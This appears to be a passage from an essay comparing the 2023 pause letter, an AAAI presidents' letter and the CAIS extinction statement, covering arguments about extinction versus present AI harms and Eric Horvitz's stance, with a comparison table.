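In their letter, the AAAI presidents recommend many actions to governments, companies and researchers, but they don't say which of their five risks matters most or how any of them compares with dangers outside AI. The statement on extinction ranks a risk but proposes no policies. The two texts don't contradict each other, so a person could sign both.

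### Why the statement is so short

The Center for AI Safety wrote in a short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people were already discussing many risks from AI, but that it could be difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center wanted to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A belief becomes common knowledge only when the people who hold it also know that the others do. A researcher who worries about extinction but expects her colleagues to laugh has a reason to keep quiet. If her colleagues reason the same way, none of them finds out how many agree, which a public list of names can show them. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the preamble is more than twice as long as the statement.

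David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the aim was to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He said that pushing for a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message".

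This worked, judging by the range of people who signed. Sam Altman signed, as did Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had just asked Altman's company to stop training larger models. Altman favoured government licences for large models and an international agency like the one for atomic energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also signed, had argued that March for shutting down all large training runs. A government could learn almost nothing from the sentence about what the signatories wanted it to do.

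The AAAI presidents may have dealt with the same difficulty differently, by including general policies and leaving out the risks they were most likely to disagree about.

In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks said that reducing the risk would take global action, with as much effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. That is at least the outline of a policy, but the signatories endorsed only the 22-word statement.

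### The case for naming extinction

The best argument for using the word "extinction" is that nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards. Governments often write safety rules after an accident has shown what was missing, which works fairly well for aircraft and medicines. Precautions against extinction have to come first, while people still disagree about the danger. Hendrycks made a similar point in the press release. He said that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He wanted the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists had before anyone built an atomic bomb.

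The argument holds even if extinction is unlikely, because a 1% chance that everyone dies would justify far more work than most risks receive. But it depends on people saying what they are worried about, which general wording can hide. The AAAI presidents' letter mentions "longer-term effects", which could mean anything from unemployment to human extinction. An official who read it in April 2023 would not have guessed that a few weeks later some of the presidents would list the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

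The statement also does not depend on machines turning against people. According to Bova, Hendrycks described several ways AI could endanger whole societies, including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics and misinformation on a global scale. He also thought people might come to depend on AI so heavily that they could not simply shut it down. The bioweapon requires only a malicious person with a capable tool. Misinformation can do great damage to a society, but it is not an obvious route to extinction.

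The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is the weaker part of the extinction statement's case. Both have killed large numbers of people, and researchers can use that history to estimate how bad the next event might be. Extinction from AI had no such record, so the comparison rested on arguments about systems that did not yet exist.

### The case for present harms and benefits

Present harms have identifiable victims, and people can test the remedies. A hospital can measure whether a diagnostic model makes more errors for some groups of patients, change the model and measure again. No one can check in this way whether a policy has lowered the chance of extinction from, say, 2% to 1%. Researchers and regulators have limited time, so there is a good argument for using it where they can tell whether they are succeeding.

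The AAAI presidents described the uses of AI before its risks, and so came close to arguing that the benefits should be weighed along with the risks. If AI improves cancer screening, for example, then a fear that delays its use also leads to deaths, and these matter just as much even though it's hard to identify the people who die. The presidents didn't argue that anyone should neglect the longer term.

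Roose reported that some sceptics of the CAIS statement thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Their objection applied to the systems of 2023, so it gives little reason to be calm about later systems, which were the statement's subject.

Other critics said the statement distracted from harms AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, who founded the DAIR Institute, objected to hearing about the danger from people who had put billions into the companies building the technology. A critic at Human Rights Watch thought scientists should focus on known risks instead of speculative ones. Some commentators suspected the companies of trying to shape regulation in their own favour, or of making their products sound more powerful than they were.

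Suspicion about motives is reasonable for the chief executives who signed the statement on extinction, but it doesn't explain why so many academics signed, including philosophers and physicists with nothing to sell. A subtler suspicion does apply to academics, who can easily warn about a distant catastrophe because signing the statement doesn't require them to change their own work.

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, respected some of the scientists who had signed but did not see how extinction would come about. In *Existential Risk?*, he asked for a conversation about "realistic risks" instead. In July 2023, more than 1,370 people, including company founders and academics, signed another open letter, which rejected the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity, as Taylor (2023) reported for Fortune. This argument answers only one version of the worry and does not address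 Hendrycks's example of bioweapons.

Hendrycks answered the charge of distraction by counting systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use and cyberattacks among the urgent risks of AI, and by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. They clearly can, since governments regulate both car seats and nuclear reactors. But they may not do so in practice, because a legislature might pass only one AI bill in a session and devote it to whichever danger was in the news. SB 53 and the RAISE Act lend the critics a little support, because they cover catastrophic risks but not fairness. However, there is no evidence that the same legislators would otherwise have written a law about fairness, and older laws against discrimination still apply.

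### Presidents who signed both texts

At least three of the nineteen AAAI presidents signed the CAIS statement: Bart Selman, Eric Horvitz and Alan Mackworth. Selman signed all three texts, including the pause letter, and Mackworth very probably did too. The other sixteen are not among the several hundred names that the Center lists first, but as with the pause letter, a missing name is weak evidence of what a person thought.

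All three had served on AAAI's earlier panel on long-term AI futures, so their signatures seem to mark a return to a subject they had studied fifteen years earlier rather than a sudden change of mind in the year of GPT-4. However, the other four presidents who served on the panel, Dietterich, Grosz, Mitchell and Veloso, are not among the signatories the Center lists.

Selman's position is the easiest to understand, because he had also signed the call for a pause. Horvitz's is the most puzzling.

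### Horvitz and AI takeover

In the Fortune interview of April 2023, Mathews asked Horvitz what concerned him most and least about large language models. Horvitz said he was "least concerned with science-fiction-centric notions" of AI taking over, in which machines outsmart people in a way they can't escape. He added that some signatories of the pause letter had focused on this scenario. He was most worried about "bad human actors, right now" using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation, which he thought could erode democracy. Mathews had also asked whether the models could be existentially dangerous. Horvitz replied with his objections to a pause and did not answer that part of the question.

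A month later Horvitz signed the CAIS statement, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. On the same day Microsoft published Horvitz's essay *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023). It introduced a series of essays by 20 experts with early access to GPT-4, whom he had asked how the technology might help people to flourish. He wrote that GPT-4 had left him "awestruck", and raised concerns about malicious use, jobs and consequences that nobody could yet foresee. He did not mention extinction, and he doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he signed the statement.

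One possible explanation is that he was thinking of ways AI could lead to extinction without taking over. He had told Mathews that adversaries would always use AI as a weapon, and someone who worries about malicious users can believe that one of them might cause a catastrophe. The CAIS sentence doesn't mention machines escaping control, so it doesn't contradict his remark.

When Horvitz said "least concerned" in April, he may also have meant only that he ranked the danger below his other worries. A remote danger can rank last and still deserve serious work. Horvitz had commissioned a study of loss of control in 2008, when it was even more remote.

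Another possibility is that Horvitz changed his mind. Hinton had begun to warn about AI in early May, and Horvitz may have found his arguments persuasive. Or he may have shared the concern for some time without saying so publicly. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private.

Finally, Horvitz may have supported the statement's general purpose without weighing every word. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who also signed, later explained that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not focused on the word "extinction". Horvitz had called the pause an ill-defined request, but that objection would not have applied to the CAIS statement, which made no request.

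### Horvitz's later priorities

Horvitz's later writing shows how he came to combine present and long-term risks. In April 2024 he published ten recommendations in *Now, Later, and Lasting* with Vincent Conitzer, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, who had all helped to lead the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a permanent project at Stanford that grew out of the AAAI panel. Conitzer and McIlraith had also signed the CAIS statement, and Conitzer had signed the pause letter as well. *Now, Later, and Lasting* describes a growing divide between researchers who focus on the short term and those who focus on the long term, and calls both "of critical importance".

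Much of the list would have fitted in the AAAI letter. The four recommended more openness from the companies that build the largest models, and better access to data, computing and models for universities. They were more specific about several harms that the presidents had mentioned only briefly or left out. They wanted close monitoring of the effects on jobs, new laws against disinformation, and research on whether people become psychologically dependent on AI companions. They also favoured diplomacy with all countries, including authoritarian ones.

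The tenth priority, which has no counterpart in the AAAI letter, concerns catastrophic outcomes. Its examples include fast-spreading pathogens designed with AI and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". Loss of control is close to the scenario that Horvitz had been least concerned about a year earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that an unlikely danger still deserves study, so the tenth priority doesn't settle why he signed the CAIS statement.

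Horvitz and colleagues also asked for laws to "preclude deployment of powerful AI systems" that fail to meet standards of due diligence. Horvitz's position had changed somewhat since his interview, when he preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. The proposal is compatible with his opposition to a pause, because a ban on deployment would still let companies train any system they wanted.

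Horvitz signed the CAIS statement, but the word "extinction" appears neither in the letter's ten priorities nor in *A Moment in Time for AI*, his essay from that June (Horvitz, 2024). In the essay, he named biosecurity, media integrity, fairness, safety and privacy among the recognised risks.

### The three texts compared

The pause letter and the AAAI letter are almost the same length. Of the three documents, only the CAIS statement contains the word "extinction", although the pause letter comes close when it asks whether people should develop minds that might "replace us".

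| | Pause letter | AAAI letter | CAIS statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | Spring 2023, probably early April | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | About 590 words | Just under 600 words | 22 words |
| Named risks | Propaganda, loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Errors, bias, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors, effects on jobs | Extinction |
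| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; write safety protocols; build up regulation | Fund research, regulate applications, open company models to universities, share safety information, expand work on ethics and safety | Treat the risk as a global priority; no specific measure |
| Addressees | AI labs, independent experts, governments | Civil society, governments, technology companies, AI researchers | None named |
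| Signatories | 31,810 in the end; open to anyone | 19 current, past or incoming AAAI presidents | More than 350 at launch, later several hundred; AI scientists, heads of AI companies, other academics and public figures |
| AAAI presidents who signed | Selman; very probably Mackworth | All 19 | At least Selman, Horvitz and Mackworth |
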